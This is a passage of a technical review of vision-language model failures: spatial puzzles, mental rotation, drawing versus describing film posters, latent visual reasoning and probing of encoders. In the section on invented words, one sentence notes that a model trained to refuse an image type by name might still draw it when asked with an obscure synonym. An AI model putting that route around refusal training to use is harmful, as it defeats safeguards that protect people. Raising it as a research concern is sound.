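| o4-mini | 83% | 90% | 43% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 96% | 28% | 16% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1% | 86% | 60% | 40% |

Random guessing would score 25% on every puzzle except the digits, where it would score almost zero. The researchers assumed the human score for the digits after trying several puzzles themselves.

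Claude's 1% on the digits may not be a failure of imagery, because Claude did no better when it didn't have to imagine the lines. Sepehri and colleagues drew the lines into the pictures, so that the models only had to read the number. GPT-4o rose from 3% to 76%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 51% to 98%, but Claude and the three open models in this experiment scored 0%.

The same low score therefore has different explanations. GPT-4o could usually read the digits when they were visible, so its main problem is constructing them. Claude couldn't read them even then, so we can't judge its imagery from its original score. Sepehri and colleagues conclude that most of these models struggle with simple shapes in a slightly unfamiliar format.

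They did not change the prompt, however, so they were still asking the models to connect dots that were already connected. Some models may have tried to follow this instruction instead of reading the picture. Asking only "What number do you see?" would be a better perception test.

The triangle puzzle may also test perception more than it seems to. At the easiest level, 90% of the side is visible, so the answer is usually the point closest to where the line stops. Qwen2.5-VL 7B learned this shortcut when trained on easy triangles. It scored 95% on them but only 9% at the next level, where 60% of the side is visible.

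Gemini 3 Pro got only 42% of the easy triangles right, although they require hardly any extension. It may have had trouble seeing where the line ends or where the points are.

Gemini 3 Pro's 98% on the digits doesn't show that it pictured them, because the text lists the connections and a model could learn which list belongs to which digit. Sepehri and colleagues left this puzzle out of their training experiments partly for this reason.

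### Turning letters and counting shapes

Mental rotation allows a more gradual comparison because researchers can vary how far an object has to turn while keeping the question the same. In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) showed people and models two letter-like shapes at different angles and asked whether they were the same shape or mirror images. There were 3,744 trials, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

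People got 79.6% right. Four models that answered without written reasoning averaged 56.7%, and three reasoning models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged only 58.1%. The models without written reasoning made more errors as the angle grew, especially beyond 75 degrees. People also made more errors and took longer at larger angles, but their accuracy fell less.

Across angles up to 90 degrees, the models tended to be less accurate at angles where people were slower (r = −0.88). Budny and colleagues take this as evidence that the models lack serial visual processing, the ability to work through an image step by step. But the correlation comes from only ten angles, and human response time and model error both rise with the angle, so they would correlate strongly whatever caused the errors.

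Another possible cause is that the encoder represents tilted letters less precisely, since most letters in training images are upright. Researchers could test this by showing a model a single tilted letter and asking where its parts are, with no second letter to compare it to.

The best evidence for a problem with transformation comes from o3 when it could use tools to rotate and crop the images. On 100 difficult trials, with angles from 90 to 270 degrees, it got 88.8% right, compared with 75.2% for people and 48.4% for the reasoning models without tools. Once a tool had turned the letter, o3 was mostly left with the perceptual task of comparing two shapes, and it could evidently see them well enough to do that.

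The comparison isn't perfect, since the figure without tools is an average over three models. Cropping could also have made the letters easier to see.

Budny and colleagues think the same lack of serial processing explains why models miscount. When eight shapes overlapped and had the same colour, people counted them correctly 73.5% of the time and reasoning models did so 8.7% of the time. When the shapes were separate and had different colours, the reasoning models were right 99.3% of the time, probably because they could list the shapes by colour.

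Counting is a perception task and rotation is a simulation task, so if this explanation is right, a staged test could make one weakness look like two. The results with tools give some reason to doubt the explanation, because tools helped o3 with rotation but left its score at 10.0% on overlapping shapes of one colour. The researchers say this is because cropping can't isolate overlapping shapes, but the encoder may also have failed to separate them.

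### Judging the cause from a written explanation

Researchers can judge where a model went wrong by reading what it wrote, instead of asking a separate perception question. *Spatial-DISE* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on 559 questions about tasks such as rotating objects, folding cubes and assembling parts. The models averaged 28.4%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while people scored 76.8%. On questions about folding a sheet of paper, punching a hole in it and unfolding it, the models averaged 25.4%.

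Huang and colleagues conclude from the models' errors that the main problem is following rules and simulating changes, not simple perception.

A conclusion like this is weak if it rests on the models' written explanations, because these can omit the mistake that led to the wrong answer. Suppose a model writes, "The hole is near the fold, so there will be two holes close together", and then picks the wrong picture. The model may have predicted the correct result and then misread the answer options. But if its explanation describes the hole correctly and doesn't mention the options, a coder will probably attribute the error to reasoning.

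An explanation can also contain an error that didn't cause the wrong answer. In the outline puzzles, Sepehri and colleagues found models that justified a wrong answer with features that weren't in the picture. The model may have reached that answer for some other reason and made up the features afterward, though a coder would naturally call this a perceptual error. Accuracy on Spatial-DISE is so close to chance that many of the models' answers may be guesses, in which case their explanations don't show why they were wrong.

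Researchers can test a coder's error labels by rerunning the failed questions with a correct description of the scene and the answer options. They should also rerun the questions without the description, since a model may answer differently the second time anyway. If the labels are right, the description should fix many of the errors classed as perceptual and few of those classed as reasoning.

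## Drawing, describing and reasoning with generated images

If a model can generate images, we can test what it has stored by asking it to draw as well as to write. Suppose we ask it to describe the flag of a small town and then, in a new conversation, to draw it. If the drawing has the right stripes and the description has the wrong ones, the model has stored the stripes but can't put them into words. From the description alone, we would probably conclude that it had never learned the flag.

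The model isn't shown the flag in either request, so both test imagery rather than perception. Comparing them distinguishes missing information from a failure to report information the model has.

### Nine film posters from memory

Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Modal Aphasia*, using ChatGPT-5 and nine famous film posters, including those for *The Matrix* and *Back to the Future*. They asked for each drawing and each description in a separate conversation, without web search. Claude Opus 4.1 then compared the results with the real posters and wrote a list of requirements for each poster, for example that Harry Potter holds the Sword of Gryffindor. The same list was used to grade both the drawing and the description. The researchers repeated the grading three times and corrected it by hand.

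On average, the descriptions failed about 45% of the requirements and the images about 6%. In the description of the Harry Potter poster, for example, Harry holds a wand, and Dumbledore, Snape and Draco Malfoy stand around him, although none of the three is on the poster. These are the counts from one round of grading:

| Kind of error | Descriptions | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a detail | 19 of 122 | 3 of 122 |
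| Got a detail wrong | 24 of 122 | 3 of 122 |
| Included something invented | 20 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| All errors | 63 of 143 | 6 of 143 |

The third row exaggerates the difference because the researchers built that part of the list from inventions they had already found in the drawings and descriptions. The drawings had none, so the descriptions were bound to fail nearly every item. Without these items, the descriptions fail 35% of the requirements and the drawings fail 5%, which is still about a sevenfold gap.

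The result comes from one model, ChatGPT-5. Aerni and colleagues also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Grok 3 and Grok 4, but none could reproduce any of the posters. When ChatGPT-5 produced several images, the researchers kept the most accurate one, although the versions mostly differed in sharpness and colour. These choices are reasonable for showing that drawing can be better than describing, but they can't be used to estimate how common this is.

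OpenAI also hasn't published how ChatGPT-5 makes images. The language model may pass a request to a separate network that has memorised the poster, in which case the language model might never have had the details. Aerni and colleagues think it more likely that images and text share a representation.

In a later test, ChatGPT-5 was told to visualise each poster before describing it, but its descriptions still had far more errors than its drawings. However, the model couldn't generate images while it reasoned, so it had no picture to look at. A better test would be to show the model its own drawing and ask for a description. If the description is accurate, the model can perceive the details and put them into words, so its problem is retrieving them from memory in a form it can describe.

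### Faces and made-up words

Aerni and colleagues also trained two open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, to draw 600 invented people from their names alone. The portraits cover every combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five accessories. The researchers assigned the names at random, so a name gives no clue to the face. Training changed only each model's language backbone, so whatever the models learned about the faces must be there.

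Both models drew the faces accurately. When they had to pick the attributes from lists, such as the four eye colours, their accuracy was about a third as high, barely above the roughly 20% expected from guessing. The test was lenient because the researchers discarded answers they couldn't interpret instead of counting them as wrong.

Harmon is also weak at text tasks in general. The researchers replaced each name with a German description of the person's features and asked the same questions. Harmon did poorly but clearly better than chance, so weak language skills don't fully explain its failure with the names.

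A model could pass the drawing test by memorising 600 whole pictures. To rule this out, Aerni and colleagues made up 22 words, such as "pectatinul", for six colours, five patterns, four positions and seven shapes. Each prompt combined one word of each kind, giving 840 possible images. After training on 80% of the combinations, the models drew the rest with high accuracy, so they had learned what each word contributes to a picture. But they did badly, sometimes no better than guessing, when asked which real word meant the same as a made-up one.

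The results for individual attributes are too noisy to interpret. For example, Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its images, but scored below the 25% guessing rate when asked what the position words meant. There are only four such words, so the three trained copies of the model answered 12 questions about them in total. But the overall gap between drawing and describing is much too large to come from this kind of noise.

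The gap could matter for safety, because a model trained to refuse a type of image when asked for it by its usual name may still draw it if the request uses an obscure synonym.

### Separate stores, unequal access or one-way training

The gap may arise because the model has separate stores of information for drawing and for answering in words. The model may instead have a single store that is easier to access when drawing. The gap could also come from training that went only from names to images.

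Only the backbone changed, so the details of the faces can't be stored in a separate image decoder. But a backbone with billions of weights has room for two separate stores of these details, and its pathways for generating and interpreting images may have different causal roles.

One-way training could explain how the gap arose under either kind of storage. Language models that learn "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B, which researchers call the reversal curse. Aerni and colleagues consider their finding a different failure with a similar cause, because web pages are more likely to follow a film's title with its poster than with a description of the poster. With the faces, no training example linked a name to a word for a hair colour, so the failure is less surprising than a comparison with aphasia suggests.

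Researchers can test whether a model has one store of knowledge for drawing and answering in words, or two separate ones, by teaching it to answer in words about half of the things it has learned to draw. If there is one store that the model has trouble reaching when it answers in words, it should also improve on the other half, because it has learned a way to reach the store. If there are two, it shouldn't, because the store it uses for words has no information about the other half.

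Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, ran this experiment with 350 invented facts. Each fact appeared only in training images. For example, the prompt mentioned "Arvenbrock's jersey" and the image showed a jersey with the number 10. After this training, and before any lessons in words about these facts, the average scores were:

| Model | Correct in drawings | Correct in words |
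|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 31.4% | 8.9% |
| GLM-Omni | 54.0% | 14.6% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 61.1% | 20.0% |

Guessing would score 16.0% on the questions in words. Only SenseNova-U1 scored higher, mostly because of questions about size. It drew the right number 88% of the time but never gave the right number in words.

The researchers then taught the models written answers for half of the objects. On the other half, BAGEL and SenseNova-U1 improved on average, mainly on shape and size, while GLM-Omni got worse. All three scored 0% on numbers and on words shown in the images for the half without written answers, compared with 72% or more for the half with them. Training worked better when each example had the model draw the object, look at the drawing and then answer.

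For shape and size, this is some evidence of a single store with unequal access. BAGEL started below the guessing rate, so part of its gain may only reflect better-formed answers. For numbers and words, the models could have two stores, or they could have a single store but not have learned a way to access it that works for new objects.

The opposite experiment teaches facts in words and tests them in drawings, as *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* does with profiles of invented people. Failures in both directions would look like a double dissociation, but one-way training could explain both. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) also notes that recent studies often reach different conclusions about how knowledge moves between language, image understanding and image generation.

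### Puzzles that invite a drawing

A model might reason better by drawing a problem and looking at the result, even if it can't describe what it draws from memory. In the only test of this so far, o3 scored lower on the umbrella task when it drew each step, but it relied on a separate image generator to make the drawings.

Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *MENTISOCULI*, used five kinds of puzzles that are easier to picture than to put into words:

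- Form Board: choose the pieces that exactly fill an outline.
- Hinge Folding: turn a chain of hinged shapes until it matches an outline.
- Paper Fold: work out where the holes are after someone folds a sheet, punches it and unfolds it.
- Rush Hour: move cars out of the way so that a red car can leave a car park.
- Sliding Puzzle: slide the tiles of a scrambled picture back into place.

Each kind of puzzle has five levels, based on the number of steps, with 30 puzzles per level. The researchers compared models that only write, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, with models that can also draw while they reason, including Gemini 3 Pro Image. The newest date from late 2025.

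All the models scored at or below chance on the hardest level, and those that drew often did worse than their writing-only counterparts. Two video models, which tried to solve Rush Hour by generating a video that continued from the picture, never beat chance. GPT-5.1 used about 13 times as many tokens with high reasoning effort as with low, but its accuracy barely changed, whereas GPT-5 had done better with more reasoning on the umbrella task.

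The models could plan well enough to solve Rush Hour. When Zeller and colleagues gave them exact coordinates instead of the picture, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about as well as five PhD students (two of whom co-wrote the study) had done with the picture. The difficulty must therefore be in reading the picture or in working out visually how the cars move.

To find out whether bad drawings were the problem, the researchers replaced the models' drawings with correct ones. On Form Board, the two Gemini image models then scored far above chance and above their writing-only counterparts. On Hinge Folding and Paper Fold, they only caught up with those counterparts. On the two planning puzzles, Rush Hour and Sliding Puzzle, correct drawings helped them little or not at all.

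The models sometimes draw the steps wrongly and sometimes fail to use correct drawings. Zeller and colleagues call the second failure an interpretation error, but its cause could be perceptual. In Rush Hour, a model has to see which car moved between two pictures and in which direction, and it may miss the change. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL, which produce only text, gained more from the correct drawings than the models that draw, so at least some models could use them.

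What a model drew and what it wrote often didn't match. Even on the easiest level of Rush Hour, about half of the puzzles that a model solved were solved only in its drawings or only in its text. For comparison, suppose that drawing and writing each solve two thirds of the puzzles, independently of each other. Then:

solved by both = 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9

solved by exactly one = 2 × (2/3 × 1/3) = 4/9

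At the assumed success rates, chance alone would lead to half of the solved puzzles being solved by only drawing or only writing, as in the study. If the real success rates were lower, the same figure would mean that drawing and writing solved the same puzzles more often than chance predicts.

### Vectors in place of drawings

Drawing every step is also expensive. A cheaper approach is to train models to reason with visual latents, internal vectors meant to serve as images. At a special marker, the model stops choosing words. For a fixed number of steps, typically no more than a dozen, it feeds its latest internal vector back in as the next input, and then it starts writing again. During training, researchers provide a helper image, such as an enlarged part of the original picture, and minimise:

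loss = text loss + γ × distance(z, z*)

Here z is the model's latents, z* is the vectors computed from the helper image, and γ is the weight on the second term. The first term rewards the right words, and the second rewards latents that resemble the helper image. Neither term requires the words to depend on the latents.

Models trained in this way often outperform the models they started from, but the latents may not be the reason. Zeller and colleagues trained models on Rush Hour puzzles with two such methods, and then again without the latents. With Mirage, the model solved 85 of 150 puzzles with latents and 88 without. With Latent Sketchpad, it solved 50 with latents and 63 without.

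*Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) shows in 24 examples that a model's visual tokens change when the image changes, and treats this as evidence that the model uses them. This shows only that the image affects the tokens. To find out whether the tokens affect the answer, researchers have to alter the tokens directly.

Luo, Dugad and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Imagery That Matters*, did so with four models and 100 problems for each. They recorded a model's reasoning, altered either the latents or the text, and measured how likely the model was to give its original answer. In most cases, altering the latents made less difference. For Mirage, they plotted the log-probability of each answer after the change against its value before and fitted a straight line. A slope of 1 suggests no effect:

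| Change | Slope: latents | Slope: text |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Replaced with those from another problem | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Shuffled | 0.93 | 0.68 |

The slope is an imperfect measure because it would stay at 1 if a change lowered every log-probability by the same amount. The first and last rows also come from only 39 problems. For Monet, another of the models, all the text was removed, including any statement of the answer, so the text was bound to matter more.

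The evidence from accuracy is easier to interpret. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including Monet, on two benchmarks. In every case, at least one way of skipping the latents or replacing them with something uninformative kept accuracy within 2 points of the original. Some replacements did more harm. On a third benchmark, setting the latents to zero cut the accuracy of one version of Monet from 76% to 41%. But that version scored 78% when it skipped the latents, so the zeros probably disrupted the model rather than depriving it of useful information. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) reports that Monet's answers barely changed even when all its latents were the same vector.

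In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) trained five versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and got a similar result. Corrupting the latents changed accuracy by at most about 4 points, or 8 of 191 questions. They also used linear probes to predict the letter of the correct option. The probes were right 49 to 69% of the time when applied to the vector that produces the answer, but only 33 to 42% when applied to the latents. Always choosing the most common letter would be right 37% of the time.

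Zhang and colleagues conclude that the answer forms after the latents. But a latent could be useful without containing the answer letter. If it recorded that a scarf is red, a probe still couldn't recover from it that "red" was option C. The corruption test is therefore the better evidence that these models make little use of their latents.

They also found that the versions whose latents most resembled the helper images were the least accurate (r = −0.94). This correlation mostly reflects a difference between two groups. Two versions trained in stages had the closest resemblance and scored 57%, while the other three scored about 70%. This isn't enough to establish a general trend, but it shows that latents can look more like the right image without improving the answers.

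### When a model does use its latents

Viveiros and colleagues blame the training data. The helper images are mostly parts of the picture that the model can already see, so it has little reason to use the latents. To test this, they covered the relevant part of each picture and trained a model with latents that still contained that part. The model answered 75% of the questions correctly with the right latents and 59% with random noise. When nothing was covered, it scored 79% with either.

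They also trained a model on puzzles about rotating Tetris-like shapes, with a helper image that showed the rotation. These were its scores with different latents:

| Latents | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the correct helper image | 86% |
| The model's own | 33% |
| From a random helper image | 30% |
| All zeros | 25% |

The model originally scored 33%, when guessing would score 25%, but it scored 86% when the researchers supplied a representation of the rotation. The second result locates the failure more precisely, because it shows that the model could use the representation, read the answer options and report its choice reasonably well. The remaining problem is producing good latents itself, although the model may also have misread the original shape.

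Luo and colleagues propose AnchorSim, a training method to make models rely on their latents. The model predicts each next word twice, once with the latents and once without, and training rewards a difference between the two predictions. Because that reward alone could encourage nonsense, the model also learns to imitate a slowly updated copy of itself that has the correct answer.

Before this training, disturbing the latents changed 15 to 17% of the model's final answers and didn't lower its accuracy. Afterwards, it changed 29 to 37% and lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. Disturbing the text had similar effects before and after training, so the change was specific to the latents.

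Overall accuracy improved less. The average score on nine benchmarks rose from 48.9% for the original model to 59.7% after ordinary training with latents, and then to 62.4% with AnchorSim. About 9 points of the first gain came from two benchmarks, VSP and CoMT, which had also supplied training data. Some of the 2.7 points gained with AnchorSim may come from the extra training or from imitating a copy of the model that had the answers.

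AnchorSim also doesn't require the latents to be picture-like. A compressed verbal hint such as "turn left at the second gap" would satisfy the training objective if it usefully changed the next words. Researchers could test for picture-like content by replacing the latents for a shape turned left with those for the same shape turned right and checking whether the answer changes to match.

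## What probes find inside models that answer wrongly

When a model gives a wrong answer about a picture, the information it needed may still be in its internal vectors. To check, researchers train linear probes on these vectors and compare the probes' predictions for new pictures with the model's answers. They can do this at the encoder's output, after the projector and at each layer of the language model.

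Suppose a model answers wrongly when asked whether a door in a photograph is ajar. If probes fail at every stage, the encoder may not have captured the gap between the door and its frame. If a probe succeeds at the encoder but fails after the projector, the projector may have lost the gap. If probes succeed well into the language model, the failure is more likely to be in how the model transforms or reports the information.

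For a yes/no question, a probe's score is its accuracy. For a quantity, such as the angle of a line, researchers usually give R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the true value for each picture, ŷ is the probe's prediction, and ȳ is the average of the true values. A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and one that always predicts the average has an R² of 0.

### Touching circles and crossing lines

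*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) is an early and influential use of this method. It tested models with simple questions about shapes, such as whether two circles overlap and how many times two lines in a chart cross (zero, one or two). GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, got 75.9% of the circle questions and 41.6% of the line questions right.

The researchers then probed two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B and Phi-3.5. They averaged the vectors of all the image patches and trained a simple classifier on 8,880 pictures of circles and another on 4,410 pictures of lines.

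| | Crossing lines | Two circles |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% | 50% |
| Probes before the projector | 99.5% and 100% | 99.8% and 100% |
| Probes after the projector | 99.6% and 100% | 99.7% and 100% |
| The models' answers | 33.1% and 37.8% | 73.2% and 83.6% |

They conclude that the language models have the information but fail to turn it into correct answers. The probes give good reason to think that neither the encoder nor the projector loses the information. The 72-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision also supports this conclusion, because it uses the same encoder as the small version but is much better at identifying which letter of a word is circled.

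However, the probes learned from thousands of labelled examples of a single task, while the models had only the question. On the line task, the models did about as well as guessing, which could also happen if they didn't understand what to do.

The probes' accuracy depended heavily on their training examples. With the same encoder, a probe trained on circles that were clearly apart or clearly overlapping did poorly on circles that almost touched, while a probe trained on the close cases got both the close and the clear ones right. A language model that has mostly learned from clear cases might similarly use a rule that fails on close ones, even though the encoder's vectors contain the answer.

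### A line that points at the top dot

Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) used a picture of a short sloping line at the lower left and a column of 11 dots down the right edge in *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*. If extended, the line would hit the top dot, but most people think it would hit a lower one. When 131 people counted from the top, their average answer was 4.65, and only six gave the correct answer, 1.

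This tests simulation, because the line is visible but its extension isn't. Qwen2.5-VL 32B made a similar mistake. Counting from the top, it answered 5.22 on average, an error of 4.22 dots. Counting from the bottom, where the correct answer is 11, it answered 5.40, an error of 5.60 dots.

The researchers trained probes on 68 similar pictures, with lines at 17 angles. At the encoder's last layer, a probe recovered the angle with an R² of 0.985 and an average error of 2.23 degrees. At the language model's input, the R² was 0.981 and the average error 2.43 degrees. Another probe predicted which dot the line would hit, with an average error of about 0.7 dots (the paper gives both 0.61 and 0.71). The model's own errors were six to eight times as large as this probe's.

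Watanabe and colleagues attribute the bias to processing after the encoder because the angle is still accurate when it reaches the language model. They also used a method called the logit lens to look for the point where the answer goes wrong. It converts the vector at a middle layer into probabilities for the next word, as if that layer were the last.

Watanabe and colleagues wrote the start of the model's reply and tracked the probabilities of the digits 1 to 9 across its layers. When the reply began "The line would hit the", 1 was the most likely digit in roughly layers 35 to 45 of 64, with a probability of 0.40 to 0.50. By the last layer, its probability had dropped to 0.04, and 5 was the most likely at 0.29. When the reply began "The topmost dot is the", 1 remained the most likely and reached 0.94 in the last layer. They infer that the late layers overwrite a correct answer when the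 model has to make a visual judgment.

This part of the argument is weaker because the correct answer in the only picture they tested is 1, and the digit 1 might be a common candidate in the middle layers for reasons unrelated to the line. Testing a picture with the line pointing at the seventh dot would help. If 7 rose in the middle layers and then fell, we could be much more confident that the model had computed the correct answer and then replaced it.

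The choice of picture also exaggerates the gap between model and probe. Someone who ignored the line and always chose the middle dot, number 6, would be wrong by 5 dots in both directions, close to the model's errors of 4.22 and 5.60. If the lines pointed at all 11 dots equally often, the same strategy would have an average error of only:

(5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 11 = 30 / 11 ≈ 2.7

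The probe's error is an average over many angles, while the model's comes from a single picture with the correct dot at the end of the column. The researchers recommend that future tests put the correct dot in the middle. However, a preference for the middle can't explain every model's answers, because GPT-5.5 Instant's averaged 8.03 from the top and 2.48 from the bottom, well below the middle of the column.

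The probe that predicts the dot also solves an easier problem than the model does, because it can learn from examples which angle goes with which dot and never has to extend a line. The study is good evidence that the model encodes the angle correctly, but it doesn't show whether the model extends the line incorrectly or extends it correctly and then reports the wrong dot.

Changing the instructions didn't help much. The average answer was 5.45 with the standard prompt and stayed between 5.10 and 5.35 when the researchers told the model that the picture was an illusion, asked it to ignore prior knowledge, or made it reason about the picture in writing. It fell to 1.35 only when they revealed the answer.

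### Depth that the drawn maps lose

An object can look too wide to fit through a gap just because it is closer to the camera. In one computer-generated scene from *CueClash* (Dan, 2026), a cube is 132 pixels wide and the gap behind it is 60 pixels wide. On the ground, the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap is 1.85, so the cube fits. Dan built a test of such scenes with true-or-false statements. A model that only compared shapes in the picture would get half of the statements wrong.

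At low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash got 76 to 86% of the statements right. On a subset of 600 statements, Dan replaced the picture with the objects' ground coordinates and an exact definition of each relation, and the models got 99 to 100% right. They can evidently reason about the layout once they have it, so the main difficulty is getting it from the picture.

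Dan also asked models to draw a map by listing each object's position as seen from above. GPT-5.5's maps of these scenes kept only 0.61 of the true ratio of depth to width, the same as copying positions straight from the picture would give. Opus 5.5's maps kept 0.83.

These models are closed, so Dan probed two smaller open models instead. Each probe predicted an object's position on the ground from the average vector of the image tokens covering that object.

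| | Qwen3-VL 4B | Qwen3-VL 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Depth at the language model's input (R²) | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Depth at a later layer (R²) | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Depth-to-width ratio in drawn maps (1 = correct) | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Statements correct, using the probe's layout | 80.2% | 70.8% |
| Statements correct, using the drawn map | 31.5% | 38.1% |
| Statements correct, the model's own answers | 61.8% | 63.3% |

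Depth information therefore reaches the language model, but most of it is missing from the maps. The comparison is unequal, because the probes were trained on correct positions and the models had no practice drawing maps. The 4B model often put all the objects at nearly the same depth, so it may not have understood the task well.

The probe's success also doesn't show that the model has computed a three-dimensional layout. Dan trained the same kind of probe on exact measurements of the picture, such as each object's height and width in pixels, without using the model. This probe recovered depth with an R² of 0.87, and a more flexible method reached 0.95. Objects farther away tend to appear higher in these pictures, so with enough examples, it is possible to learn to estimate depth from measurements of the picture alone. The model's internal vectors may contain little more than such measurements.

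On statements where the picture was misleading, excluding those about which of two objects was closer, a probe at the position just before the answer got 65.8% right, while the model's answers got 51.0%. The same control, a method that used only the measurements, got 65.2%, so the probe's higher score doesn't establish that the model represented the correct answer internally but didn't output it.

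The two small models have another problem that the probes alone wouldn't reveal. When Dan gave them the ground coordinates instead of a picture, they got only 53.0% and 55.8% of the statements right, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Because they had a perfect layout, this is a failure of transformation or report, unlike that of the larger models, which did well once they had the coordinates.

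To check whether the models use the decodable depth, Dan edited the image tokens of two objects as if they had swapped depths. At layer 12, a strong version of this edit changed 6.7 to 8.8% of the answers about which object was closer, compared with 2.1 to 2.9% for a random edit. So the answers depend slightly on this information. But the edit may also have changed the objects' apparent height in the picture, because height and depth are closely related in these scenes.

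### The failure point changes with the task

Charts show how one model can fail at different stages depending on the question. Tartaglini and colleagues used probes to separate failures of encoding from failures to extract what the encoder captured. Their probes recovered the position of every point in a scatter plot with 100% accuracy from the encoders of all three models they tested. Inside the language models, the results differed:

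| | Probes in the language model | Accuracy of the model's own list of coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Improve layer by layer but never match the encoder | 91% on the simplest plots, falling to 20% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Drop sharply and don't recover | 60% at best, falling to 20% |
| InternVL3 | Stay fairly accurate | Close to perfect, even with many points |

The model whose language layers kept the positions in a readable form was also the best at listing them. With only three models, this could be a coincidence, but another experiment supports the same explanation. When the researchers gave Llama 3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision the correct coordinates, both models did substantially better on most basic questions, so the problem for these questions is mainly in transfer.

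The explanation doesn't work for every question about the same kind of chart. In plots with 16 to 128 points, correct coordinates made all three models worse at judging correlations and assigning points to clusters. None of the models ever counted 16 points correctly, including InternVL3, which could list their positions. Its counting errors must come from a stage after it encodes the points, or from a separate process that doesn't use the list.

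Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, found a different pattern with diagrams of five labelled nodes connected by arrows. Qwen3-VL 8B named the colour of an arrow correctly 80.6% of the time. It did little better than the 50% expected from guessing when asked which way an arrow pointed (53.9%) or whether a path of several arrows connected two nodes (55.9%).

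Probes recovered a node's colour and shape from the encoder's vectors near that node, and the number of nodes or arrows from vectors all over the picture, including the blank background. But no single vector in the encoder gave more than a weak signal about the arrows' properties. An arrow's direction became easier to recover later, in the language model, from the vectors at the words in the question that named the two nodes.

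A low probe score in the encoder followed by a high score in the language model is evidence against an encoding failure. The question doesn't state the direction, so the language model can only have got it from the image vectors. The information was probably spread over several vectors, and a probe that reads one vector at a time would miss it.

The evidence for paths of several arrows is weaker, because the probes were only slightly better than chance. Yoshida and colleagues also report the score of the best position in each layer, which raises scores even when there is no signal. With 200 pictures and two possible answers, the accuracy of a probe that guesses has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If there were 250 independent positions, the best one would typically reach about 60% by luck. The positions aren't independent, so the effect should be smaller, but comparing the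 best score with 50% still overstates the evidence.

### Images on which the encoder's signal is weaker

In most of these studies, at least one probe does far better than the model. Zhang (2026) also argues in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* that models have visual information they don't use, but some of the results suggest that encoding can contribute to the problem.

Zhang blurred the part of each picture that mattered for the question and measured how much a model's probabilities for the next word changed. Across six models and three benchmarks, the probabilities barely changed for 40 to 97% of the questions. Zhang then took 83 pictures where blurring had barely changed Qwen3-VL 8B's probabilities and trained probes on the encoders of all six models to tell blurred pictures from clear ones. The probes were 72 to 79% accurate, while blurring changed the models' most likely next word in only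 2 to 11% of cases.

Zhang calls the difference between these two numbers the gap between encoder and language model. For Qwen3-VL 8B, it is:

0.734 − 0.024 = 0.710

This gap looks large partly because guessing would already give the probe an accuracy of 0.50. The gap would still be 0.50 if the encoder contained no trace of the blur and the model's answers never changed.

It is more informative to compare the same probes on different pictures. On pictures where blurring did affect the answers, their accuracy was 86 to 91%. We can rescale the scores for Qwen3-VL 8B so that guessing is 0 and perfect detection is 1:

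(0.734 − 0.5) / 0.5 ≈ 0.47

(0.893 − 0.5) / 0.5 ≈ 0.79

The encoder's signal was clearly weaker on the pictures that the model seemed to ignore, so part of the model's insensitivity to blur may start in the encoder. This doesn't refute Zhang's conclusion, since the probe still detected the blur far more often than the answers changed.

The probe also detects blur, not the answer to the question. A blurred bus is still recognisably a bus, so a model that keeps saying "bus" hasn't necessarily ignored the picture. On POPE, a benchmark about whether objects are present, Qwen3-VL 8B got 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of the questions wrong and none of the most sensitive fifth. The pattern reversed on MMVP, which tests finer visual details, with error rates of 15.0% for the least sensitive fifth and 25.0% for the most sensitive.

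### Why a failed probe doesn't prove absence

A linear probe can only add up the numbers in a vector, each with its own weight. Some information can't be recovered this way, even if it is all there. Suppose that a picture shows two arrows and that a model stores the direction of each as a number, u and v, with +1 for left and −1 for right. We want a probe that tells us whether the arrows point the same way. It computes w₁u + w₂v + b, which should be positive when they do and negative when they don't:

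- Both left: w₁ + w₂ + b > 0
- Both right: −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0
- Left and right: w₁ − w₂ + b < 0
- Right and left: −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the first two lines gives b > 0, and adding the last two gives b < 0. No weights can satisfy both, so the probe fails, although multiplying u by v would give the answer.

A language model can do this kind of multiplication, or something equivalent, in a later layer. This is one reason the drop in LLaVA-OneVision's probe scores doesn't prove that it lost the positions of the points. The low depth score at the input of Qwen3-VL 8B calls for similar caution, also because Qwen3-VL feeds extra features from the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. Its later layers therefore have visual information that the probe at the input couldn't use.

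More flexible probes can find such information, but they can also compute more of the answer themselves. With enough training, a powerful probe might learn to solve the task from the raw pixels, and we would learn little about the model from its success.

### Controls for a successful probe

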